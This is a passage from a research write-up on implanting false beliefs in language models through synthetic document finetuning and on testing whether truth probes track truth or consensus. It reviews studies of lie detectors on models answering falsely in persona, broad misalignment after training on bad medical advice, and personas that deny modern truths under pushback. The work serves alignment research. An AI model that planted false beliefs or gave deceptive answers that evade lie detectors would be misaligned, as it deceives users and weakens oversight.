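A negative value means that the model prefers the false answer. In their written answers, the models gave the false version 21% to 28% of the time when 10% of the training passages were false. At 50%, most models gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or 100%, they gave it 79% to 91% of the time. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Ambiguous answers became rarer as the share of false text rose, falling from 35% to 15% in the 3-billion-parameter model, so the models were switching answers and not just becoming confused.

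Churina and colleagues then looked for the layer at which the answer changes. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activation at the end of the prompt into scores for the next token, a step the model normally performs only after its last layer. In the zebra example, "zebra" scored higher than "okapi" in the early layers both near the start of training and much later, but in the later version "okapi" overtook it around layer 9. In a question about the fastest animal, the correct answer, "cheetah", stayed ahead through more layers and collapsed only from about layer 26.

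These examples suggest that the correct answer can survive in early layers after the output has changed. But there are only two of them, and the logit lens shows which word a layer would predict, not whether the model represents a statement as true. A model that had learned to repeat a falsehood without representing it as true could produce the same curves. The wording of the question also mattered. For the hockey puck, a fill-in-the-blank prompt produced the false answer with 10% false text, while a direct question did so only at 100%.

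### Traces in unrelated text

SDF leaves traces of the implanted fact in a model's activations even on unrelated web text. Slocum and colleagues studied these traces in layer 15 of Qwen3-1.7B, using six implanted facts and 2,000 text samples. Here, δ is the average change in activations.

To interpret δ, they inserted it into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word, then looked at the 20 tokens the model rated most likely. Many of these tokens related to the implanted fact. When they added δ to the trained model's activations as it answered random prompts, the model wrote text that resembled the synthetic documents.

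Training on fewer documents weakened these traces but also weakened the belief. Extra web text weakened them without that loss, but took more computation.

This matters for the adversarial probes because Slocum and colleagues left web text out of that training run to save computation, which may have left stronger traces in the model than the usual recipe would. But the documents covered 40 subjects, so no single subject dominated the training.

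### Comparing island claims with island claims

On the fever island, a trace of this kind could make a probe look as if it rejected the truth. Suppose that training shifts the score of every statement about the island by the same amount, u:

score = a · truth + b · consensus + u.

If a probe tracks truth perfectly (a = 1 and b = 0) and u is −1.5, the true statement about the well scores −0.5 and the false statement about the mist scores −2.5. If the researcher uses ordinary facts, such as the location of Paris, to set the threshold at 0, the probe classifies both statements as false. The statement about the well still scores 2 points higher than the one about the mist, as it would without the trace, because subtracting one island statement's score from another's cancels u.

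Researchers should therefore compare implanted statements only with other implanted statements. Likewise, when they train an adversarial probe, both the true and the false examples should come from the island's disputes. If the true examples come from the real world and the false ones from the island, the probe can get every answer right by detecting which statements are about the island.

The cancellation fails if the trace differs between island claims, which it may well do. Thousands of sermons and letters state that the mist causes the fever, while no document states that the well does. A probe that detects whether a sentence appeared in training would score the mist claim higher and seem to track the islanders' opinion. The designer can check for this using beliefs that every islander holds but that rarely appear in the documents, and fringe claims that appear often. If the probe scores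 the fringe claims higher, it is responding to repetition.

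## What models learn when testimony and evidence conflict

The fever island is a useful test only if a model can conclude that the well causes the fever, although no document states this and thousands give the mist as the cause. Separate studies have found that models can sometimes infer an unstated fact from scattered records, but that they readily learn a falsehood that many documents state consistently.

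### Inferring a fact that no document states

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that appeared in a model's training data but not in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) demonstrates this clearly. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". The distances for City 50337 fitted Paris, but no document named Paris. The researchers then asked the model which city the number stood for, with no distances in the prompt.

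The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that no single distance gave the answer away, and added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures memorised in pretraining. They trained ten models, each on 5,045 examples for each of five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a typical local food from a list whose other options came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

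The same researchers also tested other kinds of hidden fact. Models trained on individual input-output pairs from 19 arithmetic functions could write out most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. They were only slightly better than the baseline at composing two functions. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, the models identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly. A name such as "City 50337" may therefore help by giving the model something to attach its conclusion to.

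One task shows that models can combine evidence from many documents. Researchers trained models on individual flips of a biased coin, then tested whether they could tell a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated probabilities were inaccurate, but they differed enough for the researchers to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The island's records are an easier statistical problem, because illness rates of 30% and 3% are much further apart.

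The models seem to have drawn these conclusions during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt and didn't let the model reason in writing, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities and the coins, so the trained models are unlikely to have answered by recalling examples and solving the puzzle on the spot. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. Both models are now old, so current models can probably do better.

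### Why the island is harder than the city

No document in the city experiment disagreed with the evidence. Every training example also depended on the hidden location, so working out that location improved the model's predictions. On the island, only the records depend on the well, while the sermons depend on what the islanders believe.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each entry in a ledger states whether a household fell ill. The uncertainty about an event with probability p, in bits, is

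H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Across the whole island, 16.5% of households fall ill, so a model that predicts illness without using the wells has an uncertainty of H(0.165) = 0.65 bits per entry. Using each household's well and that well's illness rate reduces this to ½H(0.30) + ½H(0.03) = 0.54 bits, a difference of about 0.11 bits. By comparison, a model that gives the word "mist" a probability of 50% where a sermon uses it has a loss of one bit each time.

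Training therefore rewards learning what the islanders say much more than learning why they fall ill. A model can learn both, but it could also save all 0.65 bits by memorising who fell ill, without connecting illness to the well. To make memorising harder, the records should cover many households over many years, and the designer should avoid training on the same entries repeatedly, even though repetition is an easy way to implant a plausible fact.

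On the island, the model must also combine different kinds of document, such as the ledger of the sick and the well-keeper's book. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a related skill in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross always answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text described these habits without giving examples. The researchers then gave each model a conversation in which its own past replies showed one of the habits, and asked the model its name.

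GPT-4o was the only model that reliably identified a chatbot, and it did so only for Pangolin. It gave the name Axolotl less often after a run of vowel-heavy replies than it did with no examples. The models were better at describing the chatbot's habit than at naming the chatbot, but they could describe the habit from the conversation alone. Asking for a name may also have made the task unnecessarily hard, since chat models already have a habitual answer to that question.

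In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies in which more and more words began with a vowel. A copy already trained on the chatbots' descriptions picked up this pattern more strongly than a copy that wasn't. The researchers always trained on the descriptions first, because earlier work suggested that facts should come before their implications. An island designer may likewise need to introduce the households and their wells before the outbreaks.

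### Whether it matters who makes a claim

Slocum and colleagues tested whether apparent authority affects SDF by having Claude make small changes to a finished set of documents. Claude replaced the invented people and institutions with famous ones in one version, used believable fictional ones in another, and removed all names and affiliations in a third. None of these changes affected how strongly the model believed the false fact, whereas a person reading the island's papers would probably trust a surveyor's notes more than gossip.

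Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests. The effect was clearest when the model had to choose between full versions of the true and false accounts. Those accounts are highly technical, so documents in everyday language may have prepared the model less well for them. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the cause is hard to isolate.

Other work suggests that models can learn which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied what they call implicit meta-learning, using definitions marked with tags that were either reliable or unreliable signs that a definition agreed with what the model already knew. Their results suggest that models learn more readily from text that resembles sources that have proved reliable. Krestnikov also cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models trained on conflicting claims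 favoured those in more formal text.

These results don't contradict those of Slocum and colleagues, because the experiments were different. All the documents in the SDF experiment supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between sources. The documents also gave no evidence of how accurate their sources had been, whereas Krasheninnikov's models could compare tagged definitions with what they already knew. The finished SDF documents implanted most facts even without famous names, which may have hidden a small effect of authority.

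A designer could give the island's sources track records by having the preacher repeatedly get familiar facts wrong while the surveyor gets them right. The model might then learn to discount the preacher's claims about the fever. But it couldn't learn the true cause just by distrusting the preacher, because no other source states it. The track records would also make the result harder to interpret, since the model could reject the mist theory because of the preacher's record rather than the household counts. The designer would need a second version of the world in which all the sources are equally reliable on familiar facts.

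### Corpora that contradict themselves

Krestnikov's math problems, each with a correct and a wrong solution, show what happens when documents disagree. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x correctly simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11. A consistent error applies the same false rule every time, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

Krestnikov compared the probability a model gives the correct solution with the total it gives all the possible errors, because comparing the correct solution with a single error can be misleading. Suppose half of all solutions are wrong and the model can't predict which of 12 possible errors will appear. If it copies these frequencies, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is then more probable than any single error, even though the model has no preference for the truth.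 On Krestnikov's measure, copying the frequencies scores exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, but that solution's share of the total probability was 59.0%. With a separate corpus, the share was 59.4%.

The difference was large enough that Krestnikov withdrew a claim from an earlier version of the paper that models resist falsehood better when it follows several competing rules. Going from one false rule to two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the smallest model's success in pairs from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share stayed at about 48%.

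With one consistent false rule, much of the shortfall below 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the solutions were the same length, the models preferred the true one between 46.7% and 49.3% of the time. The models showed no preference for the truth in ordinary prose either. When Krestnikov consistently changed names in Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", the models preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

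In the experiment with predictable errors, the false solution replaced the product a · b with

a · b + T[s],

where T is a fixed table of ten numbers and s selects one of them. The correct solution's share fell below 50% when s was the last digit of a number in the problem, which let the model learn which error to expect. When s depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47% and 50%.

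The drop doesn't show that the models came to prefer the false rule. In the 474-million-parameter model with the easily learned rule, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability shared between it and the rule's wrong answer. The rest of the shortfall came from other wrong answers, so the model may just have been less certain of the arithmetic.

### What this predicts for a shared false theory

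The islanders all give the same wrong explanation, so Krestnikov's results suggest that next-word training won't make the model discount it for being false.

The share of documents that are false also matters. In another of his experiments, the smallest model preferred consistently false solutions in 72% of pairs when they made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% of pairs when they made up 80%. On the island, every document that states a cause states the false one, so a model asked what causes the fever will probably name the mist unless the records have a strong effect.

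Errors misled models less when they varied. When each correct solution appeared with four different random errors, the correct solution's share was 36%, compared with the 20% expected if models only copied frequencies. This is another reason to build the version of the island in which people disagree about the cause. To score it fairly, researchers should compare the probability of the well with the combined probability of the mist, the eels and the moon. Otherwise the well could rank first just because the islanders' beliefs are split among the other three.

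Krestnikov's main corpora contained no evidence of which of two consistent rules was correct, whereas the island has household records. One of his side experiments is closer to the island because it adds verification steps that link different kinds of problem, so an error in one can conflict with another. With these steps, the smallest model preferred the correct solution to a consistently false one in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. For the 86-million-parameter model, the figure rose from 51.4% to 60.5%.

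This is the most encouraging result for the island, because it suggests that cross-checks can weaken a consistent falsehood. But Krestnikov measured only pairs in this experiment, and pairs exaggerated the preference for truth elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the benefit itself shrinks in larger models, since the exaggeration also shrinks with size.

### Where a truth signal could come from

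If next-word training doesn't penalise consistent falsehoods, it is puzzling that language models have a truth direction at all. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) suggests that they have one because reliable writers resemble one another. These writers may share a formal style, for instance, or agree on certain facts, and a model can better predict the next words of a text if it works out what kind of writer produced it. The paper defines truthful text as text that agrees with most experts in a field, so its explanation doesn't separate truth from informed opinion.

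In one experiment, researchers trained Alpaca, an early chat model, on truthful answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, human judges rated 58% of its answers as truthful, up from 32% before the training. The two sets of questions had no facts in common, so the model couldn't have learned the second set of answers from the first. Training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement. The model had apparently learned to answer like a truthful writer.

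In a second experiment, the researchers trained small models on equations from invented speakers. Each mathematical symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. When some speakers were almost always right and others almost always wrong, the model correctly extended a speaker's pattern to a symbol the speaker had never used. When each speaker was right about different symbols, the model failed to do this. It even gave wrong answers for the most truthful of the new speakers, because the most similar speaker in training had been wrong about that symbol.

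The models also represented both answers internally before giving one. For a speaker who was usually wrong, a probe recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false answer 96% of the time. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation recovered it only 48% and 25% of the time. The models seem to have computed both answers, then output one depending on the speaker. Ideally, a truth probe on the island would likewise find the true cause represented alongside the islanders' belief.

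However, some speakers in the arithmetic world used the true meaning of each symbol, while no islander blames the well. The researchers say that, on their hypothesis, a model can't extend truthfulness to contexts where its training contained no true statements. The city experiment suggests this is too pessimistic, since its models named cities that no document had identified, but nobody in that experiment had supplied a false name.

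### How clustered falsehoods could produce a truth direction

Ravfogel and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that doesn't depend on writing style: detecting one false statement helps a model predict the next. If a fraction ρ of the sequences in their toy world are correct and the rest random, distinguishing the two kinds reduces the model's loss on the second fact by up to H(ρ) bits. This maximum is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99, but a truth direction still formed at 0.99.

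The incentive in real text appears weak. In one study of news articles, the chance that an event was false rose only from 2.1% to about 4.3% when another event in the same article was false.

The toy model detects false statements by comparing the text with its memory. Let e vectors stand for countries and u vectors for capitals. After a sentence that gives Rome as the capital of France, a simplified version of what the model adds to its activation is

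−e(France) + e(Italy) + u(Paris) − u(Rome).

The four vectors are at right angles to one another, so if each has length 1, their sum has a squared length of 4. If the sentence gives Paris instead, the expression becomes −e(France) + e(France) + u(Paris) − u(Paris), which is zero. The model then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length. This comparison leaves a smaller remainder after a true statement, so the rescaling makes the model's next prediction more confident than it would be after a false one. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate the two cases.

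In a version where the model learned all its weights, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same order in small models trained on ordinary sentences. They also found that an existing model, Llama 3 8B, gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the truth direction to its activations tended to raise the lowered probability. This fits their theory, although they caution that large models may form truth directions in other ways.

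If a large model's truth signal also comes from comparing statements with its memory, a probe would mark the statement about the mist as true unless the model had also linked the fever to the well. The prediction test is meant to check whether the model has made that link.

The theory also complicates one of the island's controls. Mixing true and false claims within each source stops a probe from sorting claims by source, but it also removes the clustering that rewards a model for tracking truth. Losing that clustering may not matter if the model already has a truth direction from pretraining, but researchers would need to check that the direction applies to claims about the island.

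### A test with a hidden city and false guidebooks

None of these experiments combines unanimous false testimony with evidence that could refute it without stating the conclusion. The table compares their training documents with the island's.

| Training documents | Is the truth stated? | False testimony | Evidence for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Connecting the Dots*, cities | No | None | Distances |
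| Slocum and colleagues, changes of source | No | Unanimous | None |
| Krestnikov, one false rule | Yes | Half the solutions | None in the main corpora |
| *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, arithmetic | Yes | Some speakers | None |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, toy world | Yes | Random errors | None |
| Fever island | No | Unanimous | Household records |

The results suggest that a model could name the mist as the cause when asked and still use the well to predict who will fall ill, because training on the records rewards it for using the well.

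Researchers could test this with fewer resources by using City 50337, keeping the distances that point to Paris and adding guidebooks and letters that all identify the city as Cairo. The model doesn't already associate the number with either city, so this test avoids the problem of its existing knowledge about wells and disease. Researchers should first confirm that the model identifies Paris without the added documents, since the original models often failed to name the right city.

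Researchers could then increase the number of documents naming Cairo from zero to several thousand, and track which city the model names and what distances it predicts to places missing from its training data. Paris and Cairo are about 3,200 km apart, more than ten times the average error of 283 km in the original distance predictions, so predicted distances to well-chosen places would show which location the model is using. If it names Cairo but still gives distances that fit Paris, it has learned both the testimony and the evidence. They could then use a truth probe on the statement "City 50337 is in France" to see whether the internal signal matches the testimony or the evidence.

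## Tests that separate truth from a speaker's belief without a trained world

Researchers can separate truth from opinion by having a model answer as a character who is wrong about a fact the model has learned. They can then check whether a truth probe tracks the character's beliefs or the facts. This takes less work than training on an invented world because researchers don't have to write the world and can look up the right answers.

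### Models that err when one character is named

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes an early version of this test. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, which produced 96 models. The training answer was correct when a question named Alice, but followed a rule that is often wrong when it named Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

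One set asks whether Alice or Bob thinks that a city is in the northern hemisphere. Bob says yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, so these questions fill all four cells of the island design:

| Example | In the northern hemisphere? | Bob's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Yes | Yes |
| New York | Yes | No |
| Sydney | No | Yes |
| São Paulo | No | No |

The researchers trained probes only on questions that named Alice. For those questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. They then tested the probes on questions that named Bob, where the two answers differ.

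Most probes followed the truth. To measure this, the researchers calculated how much of a gap each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUC − AUC_floor) / (AUC_ceiling − AUC_floor).

A probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions sets the ceiling, with an average AUC of 0.89, and a probe trained on Bob's answers to Bob's questions sets the floor, with an average of 0.53. The best method recovered 89% of the gap, for an AUC of about 0.85. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%.

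These results come from early and middle layers. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead, even though they did well on Alice's questions. The researchers therefore chose the layer without using Bob's questions, taking the earliest one where the probe's advantage over chance on Alice's questions was at least 95% of its maximum. Researchers working with the island would need a similar rule, because choosing the layer that gives the right answers about the fever would guarantee the conclusion.

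Probes trained on Bob's answers also did not match the model's output on Alice's questions. So whichever character the question names, the models seem to represent more than the answer they are about to give.

But every question that the model has learned to answer wrongly contains Bob's name. The researchers acknowledge that a model could instead always rely on something that matches the truth except on questions people can't check. The island comes closer to that case, since no name in the prompt marks the questions that the islanders get wrong. It would also show whether a truth signal forms for answers the model has to infer, whereas fine-tuning on Alice's questions supplied the correct answers directly.

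### Historical figures and the beliefs of their time

Nobody really believes that Sydney is in the northern hemisphere because it lies in the east. To study beliefs that whole societies held, Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 historical personas: ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. Four of these categories match the island's cells. The table gives their average scores on a truth probe in Llama 3.3 70B before any role-play:

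| Statement | True today? | Accepted in the era? | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted truth | Yes | Yes | 0.41 |
| Rejected truth | Yes | No | 0.17 |
| Accepted falsehood | No | Yes | −1.10 |
| Rejected falsehood | No | No | −0.97 |

The score for rejected truths is calculated from a gap of 0.24 that Sturgeon and colleagues report separately, so it is comparable with the others only if they used the same layer and prompt format for both. If they did, the regression from the island design gives

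a = (0.41 + 0.17 + 1.10 + 0.97) / 4 ≈ 0.66

b = (0.41 − 0.17 − 1.10 + 0.97) / 4 ≈ 0.03.

The era's opinion therefore had almost no effect on the probe, while present-day truth had a large effect. This is the closest existing measurement of the contrast between truth and consensus, because real communities held these beliefs and the statements include truths and falsehoods that were believed and ones that were not. One weakness is that Sturgeon and colleagues matched the believed and unbelieved falsehoods by topic but did not do the same for the truths.

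The model has information about what each era believed. The probe for distinguishing accepted falsehoods from rejected ones was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. Two random directions in such a large space would also be nearly perpendicular, so the cosine shows only that the two probes are about as unrelated as random directions.

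Sturgeon and colleagues then had the model adopt each persona in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character, era and limits of the character's knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical details without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning used 300 replies written in character.
- A longer procedure called Open Character Training taught the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

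The model took on the character's identity in every test reply with the system prompt and in 98.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, but in only about half with 32 biographical examples.

Probes trained on 800 true and 800 false modern statements measured whether the era's false beliefs came to read as true. The scores were scaled so that the average false statement was at 0 and the average true one at 1. After ordinary fine-tuning, falsehoods accepted in the era scored 0.43 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.36 in Qwen 3 8B, while accepted truths scored 0.86 in Llama. Fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' scores by only 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, so they were already well above 0 beforehand.

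Open Character Training had a larger effect, reported as 0.12 in Llama and 0.09 in Qwen, though elsewhere the paper describes these figures as a rise relative to rejected falsehoods. Neither form of training made the era's false beliefs read as fully true. For comparison, training on bad medical advice, which makes models broadly misaligned, made false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities read as more true, by 0.28 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen.

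With the system prompt, the biographical examples and ordinary fine-tuning, the personas still lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but least for accepted falsehoods. In one layer of Llama, fine-tuning lowered scores on the probe's raw scale by 0.07 for accepted falsehoods, 1.00 for accepted truths and 1.67 for rejected falsehoods. The gap between the era's false and true beliefs therefore narrowed because scores for the true ones fell more.

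Some of this effect has little to do with the particular character. In Llama, accepted falsehoods fell by 0.88 less than rejected ones when the examples came from the character's own biography. When Sturgeon and colleagues used facts from other characters' lives instead, the difference was still 0.67, and with neutral encyclopedia facts it was about 0.33. In Qwen, only the character's own biography produced a positive difference.

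The models' behaviour changed more than their probe scores did. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," Llama defended the era's false beliefs 14% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 62% after Open Character Training. Open Character Training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. The evidence that the models' internal representation of these truths changed is weaker, because truths the era had rejected scored lower on probes retrained for these models but not on the original probe.

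An invented world would remove the modern correction, because no text in it corrects the islanders' theory about the mist. A low score for that theory would then be harder to explain as an opinion borrowed from other text.

### Lie detectors and personas that deny the facts

Sturgeon and colleagues supplied the false statements in the user's message, so the model might never have made those claims itself. In September 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested probes on answers the models generated themselves. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once truthfully as an ordinary assistant and once falsely as one of 15 personas, giving 8,916 answers. The personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter novels.

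The researchers tested eight existing probes, one of them in two versions. Six of the nine scored an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther," so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. To remove this clue, they placed both the true and the false answers after the persona's prompt.

They also built three tests in which the false answer has a property that usually goes with truth:

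- **Likelihood.** The model sees a game that awards points for wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer the more probable continuation.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to answer 42.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The false answer uses them, while the true answer is in parentheses.

The table shows the AUC of each probe on Llama. Below 0.5, a probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

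| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Factual statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Similar instructions, with no labels used to find the direction | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
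| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

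The most common problem was that probes tracked compliance with the prompt instead of truth. Eight of the nine existing probes ranked the properly formatted false answer above the true one, and the ninth gave reversed scores on several other tests. After a persona prompt, a true answer is both unlikely and against the instructions, which helps explain why several probes did so much worse on those prompts.

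The researchers checked whether the probes had failed only because the true answers came from a different prompt. They placed both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt, so the false answers were now the ones moved from another prompt. The score of the probe based on "Did you lie?" rose from 0.33 to 0.99, and the average for all ten probes rose from 0.68 to 0.80, so moving answers between prompts can't be the whole explanation.

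The new probe is trained on the same factual chat replies as one of the older probes, plus questions on which truth and obedience conflict. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, with "Yes" labeled true. This probe was designed to pass the likelihood and compliance tests, so its perfect scores on them are unsurprising. Its success with the personas is more impressive, since none of its training examples involve role-play.

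Results on one model did not reliably carry over to another. In the test with Nora's private belief, the probe trained on factual chat replies scored 0.79 on Llama, 0.00 on Gemma 3 27B and 1.00 on Gemma 4 31B. The prompts in that test closely resemble one another, which may make scores of exactly 0 or 1 more likely. Even so, probes trained on the same data followed the character's belief in one model and the truth in another. A researcher using an invented island should therefore run these tests on the model that will learn about the island, rather than choose a probe because it worked on a different model.

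Passing all three tests isn't enough either. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on each of them but only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona's prompt, so something the three tests don't check for must have caused the low score.

On the island, the researcher can test each statement without asking the model to play anyone, which would remove the conflict with instructions. Likelihood would still have an effect, because the sermons make the model assign a higher probability to sentences that blame the mist. The probe therefore needs training examples in which the less probable statement is true.

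The new probe also had difficulty with fictional worlds. With the shared prompt, its lowest score on Llama was 0.89, for the Harry Potter wizard, and it scored 0.69 for the same character on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models may entangle facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one. An island described in hundreds of thousands of documents could cause a similar problem.

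### Truth signals that shift with the surrounding text

Context other than a character's name or a persona's prompt can also affect a truth probe. Schouten and colleagues examined how ordinary sentences before a statement change the score a truth probe gives it. In one example, the prompt asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, says that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and then offers an answer.

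Relevant information moved the scores in the right direction. A mass-mean probe on Llama 2 7B, trained without such information, gave answers an average probability of 0.49 when they appeared alone, 0.71 when the preceding sentences supported them, and 0.31 when the preceding sentences contradicted them.

Irrelevant text also had a large effect. On average, unrelated sentences shifted the score 79% as much as relevant ones did, and random characters shifted it 68% as much. Training the probe on examples that included relevant sentences reduced these figures to 61% and 51%.

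Schouten and colleagues also used prompts that labeled the supporting sentences as incorrect. A model could accept the label or rely on its own knowledge. They compared OLMo 7B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. In the later layers, the tuned version responded more to what the prompt asserted, so its truth signal may depend more on testimony in the prompt.

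The model seems to use these shifts when it draws inferences. When Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of a supporting sentence in Llama 2 13B towards "false", the scores of answers that followed from it fell by up to about 10 percentage points. The effect can also build up over time. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* cites 2026 work by Lampinen and colleagues, which found that truth representations can drift very far over a conversation.

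If a researcher puts a sermon in the prompt before testing the statement about the mist, the probe's score may reflect the sermon rather than what the model learned in training. When a model has been trained on the world, the sermons and ledgers have already shaped its weights, so the researcher can test every statement in the same neutral prompt. Repeating the test with several neutral prompts would show how much the score depends on the prompt's wording.

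### Why present-day opinion remains a problem

All these methods can separate truth from what a particular speaker believes, but none separates it from what informed people believe today, because pretraining text contains the correct answers about hemispheres, the aether and the shape of the Earth.

Sturgeon and colleagues labelled statements as true or false according to the modern consensus, so truth and present-day opinion agree on every one. The coefficient of 0.66 calculated above therefore combines the effects of both, and more statements of the same kind wouldn't separate them.

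The arithmetic questions in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* are a partial exception. They use numbers with up to four or five digits, so many of the exact sums and products may never have appeared in pretraining text. A probe that identifies a correct answer may therefore be detecting something the model computed rather than an opinion it learned from text. But anyone who did the calculation would agree with the answer, and Alice gives correct answers throughout the fine-tuning data, whereas nobody on the island does.

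## Whether the model believes the world or treats it as fiction

A model that answers 450°F when a user asks how hot to bake a cake could be in one of three states. It could take the claim as true of real ovens. It could have learned a story in which cakes bake at 450°F, much as it has learned that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. Or it could be reporting what the authors of its training documents would say, whatever it represents as true itself. These states predict different results in three kinds of test:

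| State | Questions outside the story | Warning about false training data | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Gives 450°F for any real kitchen | Keeps the claim unless its other knowledge counts against it | Scores the claim like an ordinary truth |
| Fiction | Gives 350°F unless the prompt evokes the story | Drops the claim easily | Separates the claim from ordinary truths |
| Reporting | Gives 450°F wherever the authors would have | Drops the claim only if it has its own record of the truth and the warning makes it use that record | Follows the model's own record, if it has one |

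For the fever island, a question outside the story could be whether a shipping company should add it to its routes. A model that treats the island as fiction should reply that no such place exists.

Treating the island as fiction wouldn't necessarily spoil the experiment. A reader of a detective novel can know that the doctor is the murderer while every character blames the gardener, without thinking that any of them exist. A model could likewise represent the well as the cause of the fever within the story. A probe trained on real facts might then give every claim about the island a middling score, but it could still score claims that blame the well above claims that blame the mist. The bigger threat is that the model may just report what the authors say, because most of them are islanders who blame the mist.

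### Models that pretend

To test whether SDF models treat the false account as fiction, Slocum and colleagues put the account in the prompt of a model that hadn't been trained on it and told the model to pretend the account was true. This model did well on open questions and on questions with two answers. It did poorly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas SDF models mostly keep their claims under that kind of pressure. Slocum and colleagues conclude that SDF models aren't simply pretending.

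The comparison somewhat favours SDF, because the pretending model can see the instruction to pretend. An SDF model's prompt doesn't show where the story begins, so a story stored in the weights might persist after a warning for that reason alone.

A second experiment deals with this problem by training the pretence into the weights. Slocum and colleagues wrote conversations that relied on the false fact and began each with a system prompt containing the false account, a statement that it was false and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer showed belief in the fact. Learned pretence therefore looks different from the result of ordinary SDF, at least in conversations. When they put a similar instruction at the top of documents, it prevented belief only in egregious facts, though it substantially lowered belief on the test that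 shows both accounts side by side.

Merely labelling the documents as false had much less effect. One label said the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer one also summarised the account and identified the errors, and another described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All of them weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked.

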